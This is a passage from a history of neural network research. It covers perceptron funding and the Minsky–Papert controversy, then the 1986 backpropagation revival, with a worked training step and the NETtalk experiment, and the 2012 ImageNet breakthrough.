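MIT's share is 15 to 19 times Denicoff's figure for ONR. The comparison is rough, since MIT's figure is for a whole laboratory and Denicoff's is probably for a single investigator's project, but the difference between funding laboratories and funding projects was important. Marshall Yovits, who ran Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, said the office rarely supported big projects. ARPA's money turned MIT, Carnegie and Stanford into permanent centres with their own computers and a steady supply of graduate students. The National Research Council lists four institutions in ARPA's top tier and nine in the second, and Cornell is not among them.

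O'Brien's figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's account that ONR never gave Rosenblatt the money he really needed and that he failed to get it from ARPA or the National Science Foundation. Both men may be roughly right. Rosenblatt was also testing whether memories could pass from one rat to another and looking for planets around other stars, so O'Brien may have been adding up every grant he held. O'Brien gave the figure in a memorial speech, which is not a reliable source for finances, and Olazaran found little documentation of Rosenblatt's perceptron money after the Mark I. But if O'Brien was even half right, Rosenblatt was badly short of money only in his last years.

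Denicoff said ARPA didn't fund perceptrons because it wanted applications and Rosenblatt offered "traditional science". This is only half convincing. J. C. R. Licklider, who first ran the ARPA office, justified AI as a key to military command-and-control systems, but the National Research Council reports that for the first ten to fifteen years the leading AI researchers worked with almost no concern for immediate applications. ARPA was funding the prospect of later applications, and Newell and Simon were good at promising them. According to the website Technology Stories, they defended their forecasts as a duty to warn society of developments about ten years away, and those forecasts helped to attract ARPA's attention. So Rosenblatt can't have lost his chance through exaggeration alone.

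Yovits gave a different reason. He thought a large perceptron would have been "pointless" at the time because the electronics to build one properly did not exist. His doubts carry some weight because, although he had a funding decision to defend, he was also Rosenblatt's ally and complained to Olazaran that people at MIT had disparaged Rosenblatt's work and ONR's support for it.

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) provides the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. When the group behind the Minos machine gave up neural networks, Charles Rosen spent a year and a half to two years persuading ARPA to fund the robot Shakey. He recalled that some of the people he had to convince "didn't like perceptrons", which were his team's background. The official who finally agreed seems to have hoped for a mechanical spy. ARPA then supported the robot for six or seven years. The engineers and the institute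 were much the same as before, but the subject had changed. This suggests that ARPA's advisers were prejudiced against perceptrons, though it doesn't show that Rosen would have got the money for a better Minos if they had been neutral.

### The security clearance, the slowdown and the Mansfield Amendment

Rosenblatt, who depended on military money, never obtained a security clearance. Yovits explained that Rosenblatt had taken part in some kind of peace movement during the Korean War, and that officials in those years were suspicious of any such link. He added that ONR managed to work with Rosenblatt anyway, and its support was at its height while he had no clearance. The lack of clearance may have hurt him at ARPA, but nobody Olazaran interviewed said so.

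The general climate for research better explains the turn against neural networks in the mid-1960s. Federal spending on science had grown at a record rate after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and ONR had a reputation for asking little about practical returns. From about 1965 growth slowed sharply, and agencies began to ask what their money was producing. Any line of work that had stalled was then easy to drop. Denicoff's theory was that a funding programme makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress in the first few years, after which progress becomes slow and difficult and the money moves to the next exciting field. He had often heard researchers plead for one more year. By this rule he would have cut neural networks too early, but he would also have been right to cut many other programmes that never recovered.

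The dates don't support giving much weight to the Mansfield Amendment, the best-known of the funding explanations. Congress passed it on 19 November 1969, as part of the defence authorisation for 1970, amid anger over the Vietnam War and the military's place in universities. It limited the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent relation to a military function. O'Brien called Rosenblatt its victim and said his grants had "melted like summer snow". But Widrow and the SRI group had left neural networks about three years earlier, and Denicoff insisted that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger sums well before 1969. The amendment could have affected him only in the twenty months between its passage and his death in July 1971.

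Symbolic AI came under pressure too. ARPA's managers now had to defend AI programmes by their immediate military use, and researchers complained that interim reports restricted them. But funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford barely fell. A laboratory with several hundred thousand dollars a year and a sympathetic programme manager could rewrite its justifications, and by then Rosenblatt had neither the money nor such a manager.

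### The campaign before 1969

Minsky and Rosenblatt had known each other since they were pupils at the Bronx High School of Science. Minsky worked on neural networks first. He wrote his 1954 Princeton doctoral thesis, *Neural Nets and the Brain Model Problem*, on them and then gave the subject up. Rosen told Olazaran of a "surmise" that Minsky was upset to see a newcomer win fame in a field he had abandoned for lack of success. This is gossip, and Minsky had attacked Rosen's own project, but many people remembered the two men's quarrels at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s as entertainment.

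Publicity made the quarrel worse. In July 1958 ONR and Rosenblatt announced the perceptron at a press conference in Washington, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected its machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. In the demonstration behind the headlines, a simulation on a $2 million IBM computer learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right of the field, and got 97 of 100 trials right. This was close to the easiest possible task for a machine that groups images by overlap.

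Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had contributed to their excitement. In 1959 he wrote of the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Yovits defended the publicity, saying that a government agency has to show the public what it is doing. Symbolic AI received similar publicity in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Rosen thought much of the article was rubbish but was pleased with the attention it brought his robot.

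The case against perceptrons was public long before *Perceptrons* was published. In his 1961 survey of AI, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky wrote that randomly connected perceptrons could probably never recognise a pattern such as "figures having two separated parts". Rosenblatt's book of the following year recommended the survey as an "entertaining" statement by the "loyal opposition". In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, a collection that introduced many people to AI. They left out neural networks, explaining that progress there was "barely discernible" and that they had reason for their bias. Michael Arbib, a neural network theorist of the period, later confirmed the exclusion. The collection did include two papers on pattern recognition, but ten years later the main AI conference decided to stop accepting papers on that subject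 too.

Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky began the project that became *Perceptrons*. Both have said that money was one of their motives. Minsky told Olazaran that by about 1965 neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" without getting anywhere, and that he and Papert then set out to find what such machines could do. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and said he was driven partly by seeing funds and effort "dissipated" on misleading attempts at practical applications, though most of the motive was intellectual. In the book, he and Minsky described a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a mistaken holistic view of machines and brains. The often-repeated phrase about setting out to kill the perceptron comes from the journalist Jeremy Bernstein rather than Minsky or Papert. He wrote it in a 1981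 *New Yorker* profile of Minsky, adding that Minsky saw the work as a social service to the AI community.

Papert's admission is useful because it goes against his interest, but it is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's account. Papert objected to money going into practical uses of perceptrons, while Denicoff said Rosenblatt lost out with ARPA because he had no practical use to offer. Papert's complaint better fits SRI, where Minos was learning to sort military map symbols, and the many small engineering projects of the early 1960s.

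The neural network researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that Minsky and Papert's arguments had done damage by the mid-1960s, well before publication. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Richard Duda, of the same group, remembered Minsky visiting as a paid or unpaid consultant "on a couple of occasions". In the mid-1960s SRI also hired Minsky's former student Bertram Raphael, who taught the group LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced SRI's change of direction. This is possible, but Rosen's own explanation was that the money was running out and that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". He gave both reasons together, and no one can now separate them. The testimony includes no case of an agency refusing or cancelling a particular grant on Minsky's advice.

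### Computers

Olazaran slightly overstates the case in writing that symbolic AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford monopolised access to computers in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Rosenblatt simulated his perceptron on the Weather Bureau's IBM machine in 1958 and went on using simulations. But he relied on other people's computers, whereas symbolic researchers wrote programs as their main work and ARPA bought them equipment. In 1965, for example, ARPA raised Stanford's allocation so that it could upgrade its computing and start five large team projects.

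Digital computers were also poorly suited to running neural networks. The Mark I had 400 input points, 512 feature detectors with up to 40 connections each, and 8 output units, and its circuits handled all the connections at once. A computer that does one thing at a time must look up as many as 20,480 connections for every image, and then up to 4,096 weights. If the input grows to 100 by 100 points, and the number of detectors and the connections per detector grow in proportion, the computer must look up as many as 12.8 million connections, 625 times as many. Many people at the time saw this as a bad use of an expensive machine.

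The alternative was to build special hardware, as the Cornell, Stanford and SRI groups did. Their machines stored weights in analogue form, as continuous physical quantities, but analogue computing went out of favour in about 1965 as digital machines became faster and gained memory. The symbolic researchers' equipment therefore improved each year without any effort on their part, while each new neural network machine had to be engineered separately. Rosen remembered that computers good enough for simulation became available around when his group stopped work on neural networks. By then Nils Nilsson and his colleagues found learning LISP more interesting.

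Small computers would have kept neural networks from doing anything impressive in the 1960s, whatever method trained them, but they don't explain why nobody found the right method. When the Parallel Distributed Processing group, which led the 1980s revival, trained a network with a hidden layer on exclusive-or, it took 2,232 presentations of a two-point image. Papert made fun of how slow this was, but any large computer of 1965 could have run the same experiment in minutes. The shortage of computing power prevented impressive demonstrations and hurt the field's credibility with funders.

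### Did the book end the field?

People in both camps have claimed that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* turned research away from neural networks. In 1981 Minsky told Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared up to 1969, but that "our book put a stop to those." He thought the book was too good. He and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do, so ten years passed without another significant paper. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who had founded a neural network company in the 1980s, wrote in his textbook *Neurocomputing* (1990) that Minsky and Papert had campaigned to discredit the field and divert its funds to AI. He said they did this through personal persuasion and an unpublished manuscript that they later toned down into the book.

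Minsky made his 1981 remarks before the revival, when nobody was blaming him for anything and the story flattered him. About eight years later he gave Olazaran a different account, saying of the mid-1960s that SRI "had given up perceptrons by that time" and that the perceptron project was "really dead". If so, there was little left for the 1969 book to stop. At a conference in 1988, however, he had reportedly expressed regret for the book's chilling effect. In *The problem with perceptrons*, a recorded interview from January 2011, he blamed the theory's lack of progress on a "false rumor" that a new way of training had overcome the limits, which he said had stopped people from studying networks with many layers and no loops. He left out a good deal of work, including the results on threshold degree that complexity theorists had published by then. His figures also changed, from a hundred or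 so groups in the 1969 book to maybe thousands of projects by 1989.

Minsky and Papert's admissions about their motives give some support to Hecht-Nielsen's claim that rivals campaigned against neural networks. But he was writing more than twenty years after the events, and had spent several of those years selling the technology. He had to explain to customers why it had been out of favor for so long, and a campaign by rivals was a more comfortable explanation than researchers' decade-long failure to train a second layer.

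The dates suggest that the decline began before the book came out. Widrow told Olazaran that his enthusiasm had dropped by about 1965 or 1966, when Marcian Hoff left Stanford for the chip company Intel. He must have some detail wrong, because Intel was not founded until 1968. But his group published its first results on adaptive antennas in 1967, so its move into that field had begun before the book appeared. The evidence from SRI is firmer. Its AI centre dates from 1966, and Peter Hart, who joined that year, recalled that the group already thought in terms of symbolic programs. He said that by the late 1960s the older approach had "intellectually run out of esteem". Denicoff's testimony about Rosenblatt's grants also suggests an earlier decline. Olazaran therefore treats the book as the last push in a process that had begun several years earlier.

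Widrow's case is the strongest evidence that rivalry alone does not explain the turn against neural networks. He left the field because of the impasse in training networks, and he did not move to symbolic AI. Nothing he told Olazaran suggests that Minsky's arguments troubled him.

*Perceptrons* may have deterred new researchers more than it drove existing ones away. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks while on the MIT faculty from 1967 to 1975, wrote in 1989 of "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert towards his results. His account is first-hand, though he had a grievance and a claim to priority. Papert blamed the field's sweeping reading of the book on its habit of looking for one universal mechanism. He thought sponsors had encouraged this habit by rewarding claims that an investment would have benefits beyond the immediate product.

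Neural network research remained relatively strong in Europe through the 1970s, although researchers there could read the same theorems. Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen, Geoffrey Hinton and Igor Aleksander all worked on it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill assessed AI for the British government's research council. He treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas and gave them as much attention as symbolic AI. If the proofs alone had ended the subject, it should have declined about as much in Europe as in America. This is imperfect evidence, because most of the Europeans were trying to understand brains or memory, for which parity matters little. American researchers who wanted a useful machine had an attractive alternative in symbolic AI, which ARPA funded.

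### How the verdict became the official history

Olazaran uses "closure" to mean the general acceptance of one interpretation. Closure can last without anyone suppressing the losing view, because students learn the winning methods, laboratories buy equipment that suits those methods, and conferences and collections define the subject around them. Someone who still holds the losing view has to argue against a decade of accumulated practice as well as the original reasons, often without the staff to produce competing results.

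Newell and Simon's 1976 paper on the foundations of symbolic AI shows how the process can reinforce itself. They cited the success of symbolic programs and "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how a person or a machine might act intelligently as evidence that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. An absence of rivals is good evidence when many people have looked for them with adequate means. By 1976 few people in American AI were looking for alternatives, partly because the same judgement had already steered money and students elsewhere.

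The word "specific" makes Newell and Simon's claim easier to defend. No neural network of the time could prove a theorem or plan a robot's route, and nobody had a detailed account of how one might. But Grossberg, Kohonen and others were publishing specific models of learning and memory, mostly in places where AI researchers didn't look.

In a history of AI published in 1983, Newell described an early community in which everyone interested in mechanical minds knew everyone else's work and attended the same conferences, and which then split into separate camps. He wrote that the split was "essentially complete by 1965", but he could find no event to mark it. Olazaran suggests that the event was the collapse of neural network research. Newell was one of the founders of symbolic AI, and his failure to see this, even though he dated the change correctly, suggests how thoroughly the controversy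 had been closed.

In the popular history that came out of this, Rosenblatt made wild claims, Minsky and Papert exposed them, and funding moved to AI. Claude Cruz's 1988 introduction to neural networks blames "overselling" for the setback and says that Minsky and Papert's book brought about an almost total shift in research funding. By then, supporters of neural networks were repeating the story too. It served as a warning to colleagues not to promise too much, and it replaced the embarrassing fact that the best groups had given up on their own with something more dramatic.

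Olazaran observed that people rewrote the official history again after neural networks revived. Papert parodied the new version as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI sends two huntsmen to kill its sister Snow White to keep the favour of "Lord DARPA", and they bring back the heart of a pig. The connectionists, who seek intelligence in trained networks of simple units, told a version in which a few faithful researchers had kept Snow White, or neural networks, alive. In both histories, the turning point is the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Widrow's case fits neither history, since he quit working on neural networks before the book appeared.

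## How neural networks came back, in 1986 and 2012

Olazaran names a dozen or so people who kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly outside AI. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections arrange themselves so that neighbouring points in one sheet of cells connect to neighbouring points in the next. The Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen later built on that idea to make a training method that doesn't need to be given the right answers. Kohonen, Willshaw and the American psychologist James Anderson also studied associative memory, in which a network stores many patterns in the same weights and can complete a pattern from a fragment. Stephen Grossberg published theories of networks that form categories from unlabelled examples. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron (1980), which copied each feature detector across the whole image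 and followed each layer of detectors with a layer whose output changed little when a feature shifted slightly. Rosenblatt had planned much the same arrangement for his four-layer perceptron.

Some researchers, such as David Marr, left neural modeling. Marr had published neural models of the brain around 1970, but by the end of the decade he had moved to symbolic machine vision because he thought describing neurons could not explain what vision was for.

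Anderson told Olazaran that the people who stayed were doing similar work without knowing it. In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton brought some of them together in La Jolla, California. David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, had read *Perceptrons* when it was new, along with Minsky's collection on symbolic programs from the year before. He taught courses on both and followed the symbolic approach. By 1979 he was having trouble modelling the background knowledge people use to interpret what they see and hear. He gave himself five years to find out what neural networks could do, and in 1981 he, Jay McClelland, Hinton and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group.

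The group's early arguments came from psychology and biology. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while a person recognises a face in a few hundred. The brain therefore has time for at most about a hundred steps in a row, whereas AI programs of the day took millions. This is a good argument that the brain works in parallel, but it doesn't show how to train the hidden layers, which is where the previous generation had stopped.

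### Backpropagation, step by step

Backpropagation replaces the on-off unit with a smooth one. The unit still adds up its weighted inputs and subtracts a threshold, but it then passes the result s through an S-shaped curve,

output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

which runs from near 0 for very negative s, through ½ at s = 0, to near 1 for large s. If the output is h, the slope of the curve is h(1 − h). The slope is never exactly 0, so a small change in any weight changes the final output a little.

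The exclusive-or network that subtracts AND from OR has two hidden units, A (OR) with a threshold of ½ and B (AND) with a threshold of 1½. The output unit now has a threshold of 0. All the weights are 1, except the −1 from B to the output. With smooth units, this network outputs 0.561 when exactly one point is black and 0.549 otherwise, so the output is higher in the right cases, but only slightly. One training step, with only the first point black and a correct answer of 1, goes as follows.

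1. Forward pass. A's sum is 1 − ½ = 0.5, so its output is 0.6225. B's sum is 1 − 1½ = −0.5, so its output is 0.3775. The output unit's sum is 0.6225 − 0.3775 = 0.245, and its output is 0.561.
2. Error. The output is 0.439 too low. The quantity to reduce is half the square of this, 0.0964.
3. Signal at the output unit. Multiply the shortfall by the unit's slope: 0.439 × 0.561 × 0.439 = 0.108.
4. Signals at the hidden units. Multiply the output unit's signal by the connecting weight and by the hidden unit's own slope, which is 0.6225 × 0.3775 = 0.235 for both. A gets 0.108 × 1 × 0.235 = 0.0254, and B gets −0.0254.
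5. Weight changes. Each weight changes by the signal of the unit it feeds, times the input it carries, times a step size, here 1. The weight from the first point to A rises from 1 to 1.0254, and the weight from the first point to B falls to 0.9746. The weights from the second point stay put, because that point was white. A's weight into the output unit rises by 0.108 × 0.6225 to 1.067.

Changing only the weight from the first point to A lowers the error from 0.0964 to 0.0958, matching the predicted drop of 0.0254 × 0.0254. Changing all the weights and thresholds together raises the output from 0.561 to 0.607. Training takes many rounds because the next image may reverse some of these changes.

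Researchers in the 1960s lacked a way to correct hidden units, whose right outputs nobody knows. Step 4 corrects them using the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies a hidden unit's effect on the output by the output's effect on the error. When a hidden unit feeds several units, the step adds up their error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The same rule then applies to the layer before, and so on back to the input.

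Working backwards also saves computation, because backpropagation gets every correction from one forward and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one. Changing each weight slightly and running the network again to see whether the error fell would take 18,629 extra runs for each round of changes in a network with 18,629 weights. Minsky had once built an unpublished "jitters machine" that worked this way, one adjustable quantity at a time, and it failed.

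### A method found several times

The mathematics behind backpropagation is older than its use in neural networks. In the 1950s and 1960s, control engineers looking for the best path for a rocket or an aircraft already worked backwards through a sequence of steps to calculate each one's effect. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in a 1970 master's thesis in Finnish, as a way to trace rounding errors through long computations. Yuxi Liu found in *Backstory of Backpropagation* that hardly anyone cited the thesis before the 2010s.

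Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, came to backpropagation around 1971 while trying to turn Freud's idea of a flow of psychic energy into equations. He saw at once that it would train layered perceptrons. By his account, his committee first doubted that it would work and told him to find a reputable sponsor. Grossberg told him that it was either already known or wrong. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produces ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise. Werbos wrote a simpler version, which the committee found correct but too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He graduated in 1974 by applying the method to forecasts of nationalism. The method first appeared in print in the manual of a statistics package at MIT.

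Werbos is the main source for this account and he had a grievance, but Minsky supports him on the main point. When Olazaran asked Minsky about funding, Minsky brought up the episode himself, remembered with a prompt that the man was Werbos, and said he had thought the idea trivial and impractical. Werbos also suspected that the PDP group had learned of his method by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of him, and the way Rumelhart arrived at the method makes this easy to believe.

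Rumelhart started in 1982 from Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer. He worked out the corrections as if the hidden units were linear, then put the smooth curve back in. He saw only afterwards that he had derived the slope of the error. Hinton gave him two reasons why the method could not work. Identical hidden units would stay identical, as Rosenblatt had argued, and the network would get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Small random starting weights dealt with the first objection, but the second remained open.

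Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, which he was developing with Terrence Sejnowski. Its units switch on and off at random, and each weight changes according to how often the two units it joins are on together. It could train hidden units, and its theory was beautiful, but it was very slow. Hinton also tested whether a network trained by backpropagation relearns something unusually fast after partly forgetting it, an effect he cared about. He did not find the effect and lost interest in backpropagation, but Sejnowski later found it in a network trained that way.

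Hinton returned to backpropagation after more than a year of trying to improve the Boltzmann machine. He asked his group of about ten students for a volunteer to program it, and all of them refused, objecting that real neurons "can only send bits". Twenty years after Widrow, the assumption that neurons are either on or off was still deterring capable researchers. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend. The hidden units did not form the code he expected, and he was ready to give up again until he looked at the error and saw that it was zero.

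Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in 1986, in a chapter added late to the PDP group's books and in an article in *Nature*. The article, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently. Le Cun thought the algorithm was old and its use in networks was new, which seems a fair division of credit.

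### The PDP volumes and NETtalk

The two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) presented trained networks as an alternative foundation for the study of the mind, and many newcomers first learned about the subject from them. In the backpropagation chapter, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams responded directly to *Perceptrons* by showing that small networks could learn exclusive-or and parity on four points, which were hard cases from that book. They had no guarantee comparable to Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, but they reported that the "apparently fatal problem" of getting stuck rarely occurred in practice. Minsky and Papert objected in 1988 that results on such small problems proved little about large ones.

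*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described the most persuasive demonstration, a larger network called NETtalk that turns letters into speech sounds. English spelling is a good test because it mixes rules with exceptions, such as "have", which does not rhyme with "gave" and "brave". The network reads seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The 203 input units connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units that describe the sound by features such as the position of the tongue. The network has 18,629 adjustable numbers, one for each of its 18,320 connections and a threshold for each of its 309 units.

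Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained their NETtalk network on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. After 50 passes through those words it got 95 percent of the sounds right, and it scored 78 percent on 439 further words from the same child. They played its output through a commercial speech synthesiser so people could hear it learn. At first it told vowels from consonants but used the same vowel and the same consonant everywhere, which sounded like babbling. Then it learned to recognise word boundaries, and after ten passes a listener could understand the text.

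They also tested how much the hidden layer mattered, using the thousand most common English words. A network without hidden units, trained in one layer as in the 1960s, was 82 percent accurate. With 120 hidden units, accuracy rose to 98 percent, so the hidden layer removed about eight in nine errors. But a single layer already got most of the task right, although the relation between spelling and sound is not linearly separable. *Perceptrons* left open how often a single-layer machine would be wrong on ordinary material, and here it was wrong roughly one time in five.

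A second result is relevant to the complaint that a perceptron for parity needs more storage for its weights than the data would take. NETtalk's weights tolerated so much random damage that about four bits each were enough, or some 80,000 bits in all. The researchers tested a similar network, with 120 hidden units, on a 20,012-word dictionary that took nearly two million bits to store. After training on only the thousand common words, this network got 77 percent of the dictionary's sounds right. After five passes through the whole dictionary it got 90 percent right, having captured most of the regularities without storing the dictionary.

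DECtalk, a rule-based commercial system, pronounced English better than NETtalk, which borrowed its synthesiser. Enthusiasts replied that DECtalk had taken some fifteen years to develop and NETtalk a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, answered that the comparable part of DECtalk had taken about three years. Neither side disputed that a small network had learned a useful skill from examples, which was new.

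The field grew quickly between 1985 and 1988. A 1985 meeting of the American Institute of Physics on neural networks had 60 participants, and its successor in Snowbird, Utah, had 160 a year later. Widrow went to Snowbird, heard a speaker mention his 1963 work, and had to raise his hand to introduce himself because nobody recognised him. In 1987 the engineers' first international conference drew 1,500 people. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere counted the people publishing papers in the field and found about 200 in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988. DARPA, which had passed over Rosenblatt, commissioned a study directed by Widrow. The study proposed $390 million over eight years, and DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months.

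The programme was an early bet on scaling, and Craig Fields, a DARPA official, was unusually frank about it. He called it a gamble on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and said the theory was too weak to support it.

Most of the new researchers had no earlier view on neural networks to change. Of the 700 researchers in Rappa and Debackere's 1990 survey, 34 percent came from electrical engineering, 19 percent from physical science and 18 percent from computer science. Symbolic AI research went on much as before. The evidence from 1986 consisted of working examples that anyone with a computer could reproduce. These were enough to open the field to outsiders, but they did not show that networks were the best method for any task.

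### Could it have happened in the 1960s?

Papert told Olazaran that anybody could have run the PDP group's experiments in the 1960s and that everyone knew about following a slope. He said an earlier discovery "wouldn't have made any difference", because nobody would have funded it. He is right about the experiments, but the method was not obvious, since Widrow said his group would have given its eye teeth for something like it.

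NETtalk's training time can be estimated from the 1987 paper. On a VAX 11/780, a common laboratory computer, a network of 10,000 weights processed about two letters a second during training, so one with 18,629 weights would process slightly more than one. Fifty passes through 1,024 words make 51,200 words, or about 256,000 characters at five per word, including the space. Training would therefore take about 66 hours, which fits the "few days" that Sejnowski and Rosenberg mention. Olazaran repeats a figure of about 12 hours on a VAX, which is probably the origin of the story that NETtalk learned overnight. Training that quickly would require a program about five times as fast.

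Each weight needs six arithmetic operations per letter (a multiplication and an addition each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update), or about 3 × 10¹⁰ in all. Liu estimated that the job would take a month on a 1960s computer. But the figures he used, 10¹¹ operations at 0.11 million a second, give about ten days, and the 3 × 10¹⁰ operations counted from the original paper would take about three. A good programmer could have cut the three days to less than half a day, because only seven of the 203 input units are on at any moment, so about six-sevenths of the weights need no work for a given letter.

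Running NETtalk in 1965 would therefore have been expensive but possible. However, the transcripts of children's speech did not come out until 1974, and without a synthesiser the result would have been a percentage on a printout instead of a voice. Finding the right settings would also have taken many unsuccessful runs, and few laboratories could have spent weeks of a large computer's time on them.

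Liu lists several explanations for why nobody found backpropagation in the 1960s, starting with bad luck and then the belief that neurons send only ones and zeros. The record better supports the second. Minsky raised this objection to Werbos around 1971, and Hinton's students raised it in the 1980s. Both times it stopped people who already knew of the method. Distrust of local minima, also on Liu's list, came up nearly as often.

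### The second retreat

Neural networks lost ground again from the mid-1990s, this time to rivals within machine learning. The strongest was the support vector machine, which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1992 at Bell Labs, in the laboratory where Le Cun was training networks to read handwriting. Given two classes of examples, it finds the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest example on either side. If no straight boundary separates the classes, it compares the examples through a formula called a kernel, which has the same effect as first passing them through a very large set of fixed feature detectors.

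A kernel machine is a perceptron in Minsky and Papert's terms. A common kernel counts the black points that two images share, adds one and raises the result to a power d. Expanding that power shows that the machine uses every mask of up to d points. For d = 4 on an image of 28 by 28 squares, that means nearly 16 billion masks, but the program never lists them because it only needs to compare a new image with stored training examples. The theorems on order still apply, so with d = 4 no amount of training will make the machine compute parity on five points, though other kernels have no such limit.

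Like the perceptron before it, the support vector machine appealed to researchers because its training came with a guarantee. Its error surface is shaped like a single bowl, so everyone who trains it on the same data with the same settings finds the same best answer. The error surface of a network with hidden layers has many valleys, so the result depends on the random start and on choices that people learned by working with experienced practitioners. The support vector machine's guarantee covers only finding the best boundary for the features the kernel supplies, and those features may be poor.

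Backpropagation also had a weakness in deep networks. As the error signal travels backward, each layer multiplies it by the slope of its units' S-shaped curve, which is never more than ¼. With weights around 1, ten layers shrink the signal to about a millionth of its size, and the early layers barely learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues did so independently in 1994. Researchers therefore had evidence for concluding that deep networks were impractical with the units then in use.

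However, the test results hardly justified a retreat. Le Cun, Léon Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner (1998) compared methods on 10,000 handwritten digits in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. Their convolutional network copied its detectors across the image, as the neocognitron did, but trained them by backpropagation. It misclassified 0.95 percent of the digits, while a support vector machine with a degree-4 polynomial kernel misclassified 1.1 percent. With extra tricks, both error rates fell to 0.8 percent or below. The two methods performed about equally on such small images, but the support vector machine came with a guarantee and needed less craft.

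Researchers then turned away from neural networks more than the evidence justified. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt, 2003) recalled that the organisers of the NIPS conference had noticed in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, even though NIPS had begun in 1987 as a neural network meeting. In computer vision, researchers usually came to combine hand-designed features with a support vector machine or a similar method. Liu sees a hint of this approach in Rumelhart himself, who avoided backpropagation in an early model of English past tenses by designing cleverer inputs for a single layer.

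### ImageNet, 2012

The second retreat from neural networks ended with a contest that computer vision researchers had set up themselves. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had paid thousands of people over the internet to label millions of photographs for a collection called ImageNet, and from 2010 they ran a yearly contest on part of it. Entrants had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, many of them as similar as two breeds of dog. A program could name five categories for each new image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five was right. The winner's error was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011.

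In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition with convolutional networks. Their top-5 error was 15.3 percent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent. The winning result came from averaging several networks, some trained on additional ImageNet pictures, but a single network had an error of about 18 percent, still far ahead of the other entrants. Competitors usually gained two or three points a year, so this was several years' progress at once.

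The network was a much larger version of the 1998 design, with eight layers of trained weights and 60 million parameters instead of 60,000. It trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Its units output 0 below the threshold and the plain sum above it. The slope above the threshold is 1, so the signal passes back through active units without shrinking. Fukushima had used such units in 1969, and Werbos had used a piecewise-linear unit in the paper his committee found too trivial. The main new technique was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. This keeps the network from memorising the training images by relying on particular combinations of units.

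Neural networks had already shown promise in 2011. Microsoft researchers used a deep network to cut the error rate of a telephone speech recogniser from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, and networks built by Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland recognised German traffic signs more accurately than the average person tested. Vision researchers could dismiss the first result as belonging to another field and the second as too narrow a task.

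Some of them tried to do the same with ImageNet. At the workshop after the contest, they argued over whether success at naming the main object in a photograph would carry over to finding and outlining several objects in a cluttered one, which many of them considered the more important test. Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik, a leading figure in the older approach, ran that test in *Rich Feature Hierarchies for Accurate Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (2014). They adapted a network trained on ImageNet to detection and improved on the best previous score by more than 30 percent.

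This dispute ended faster than almost any other in AI. Most entrants in the 2013 contest used convolutional networks, and the winning error fell to 11.7 percent that year, 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.6 percent in 2015. Google bought the Toronto team's company in March 2013, and Facebook hired Le Cun that December to run a new laboratory. Unlike in 1986, researchers who had built their careers on the rival method switched to networks. The contest's organisers had no stake in networks, and they measured every entry in the same way, on images that no entrant had trained on. Established researchers could explain away a network that learned exclusive-or or read aloud, but they could not explain away an eleven-point loss on a measure the whole field had accepted.

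### Ideas, data, computing power and patience

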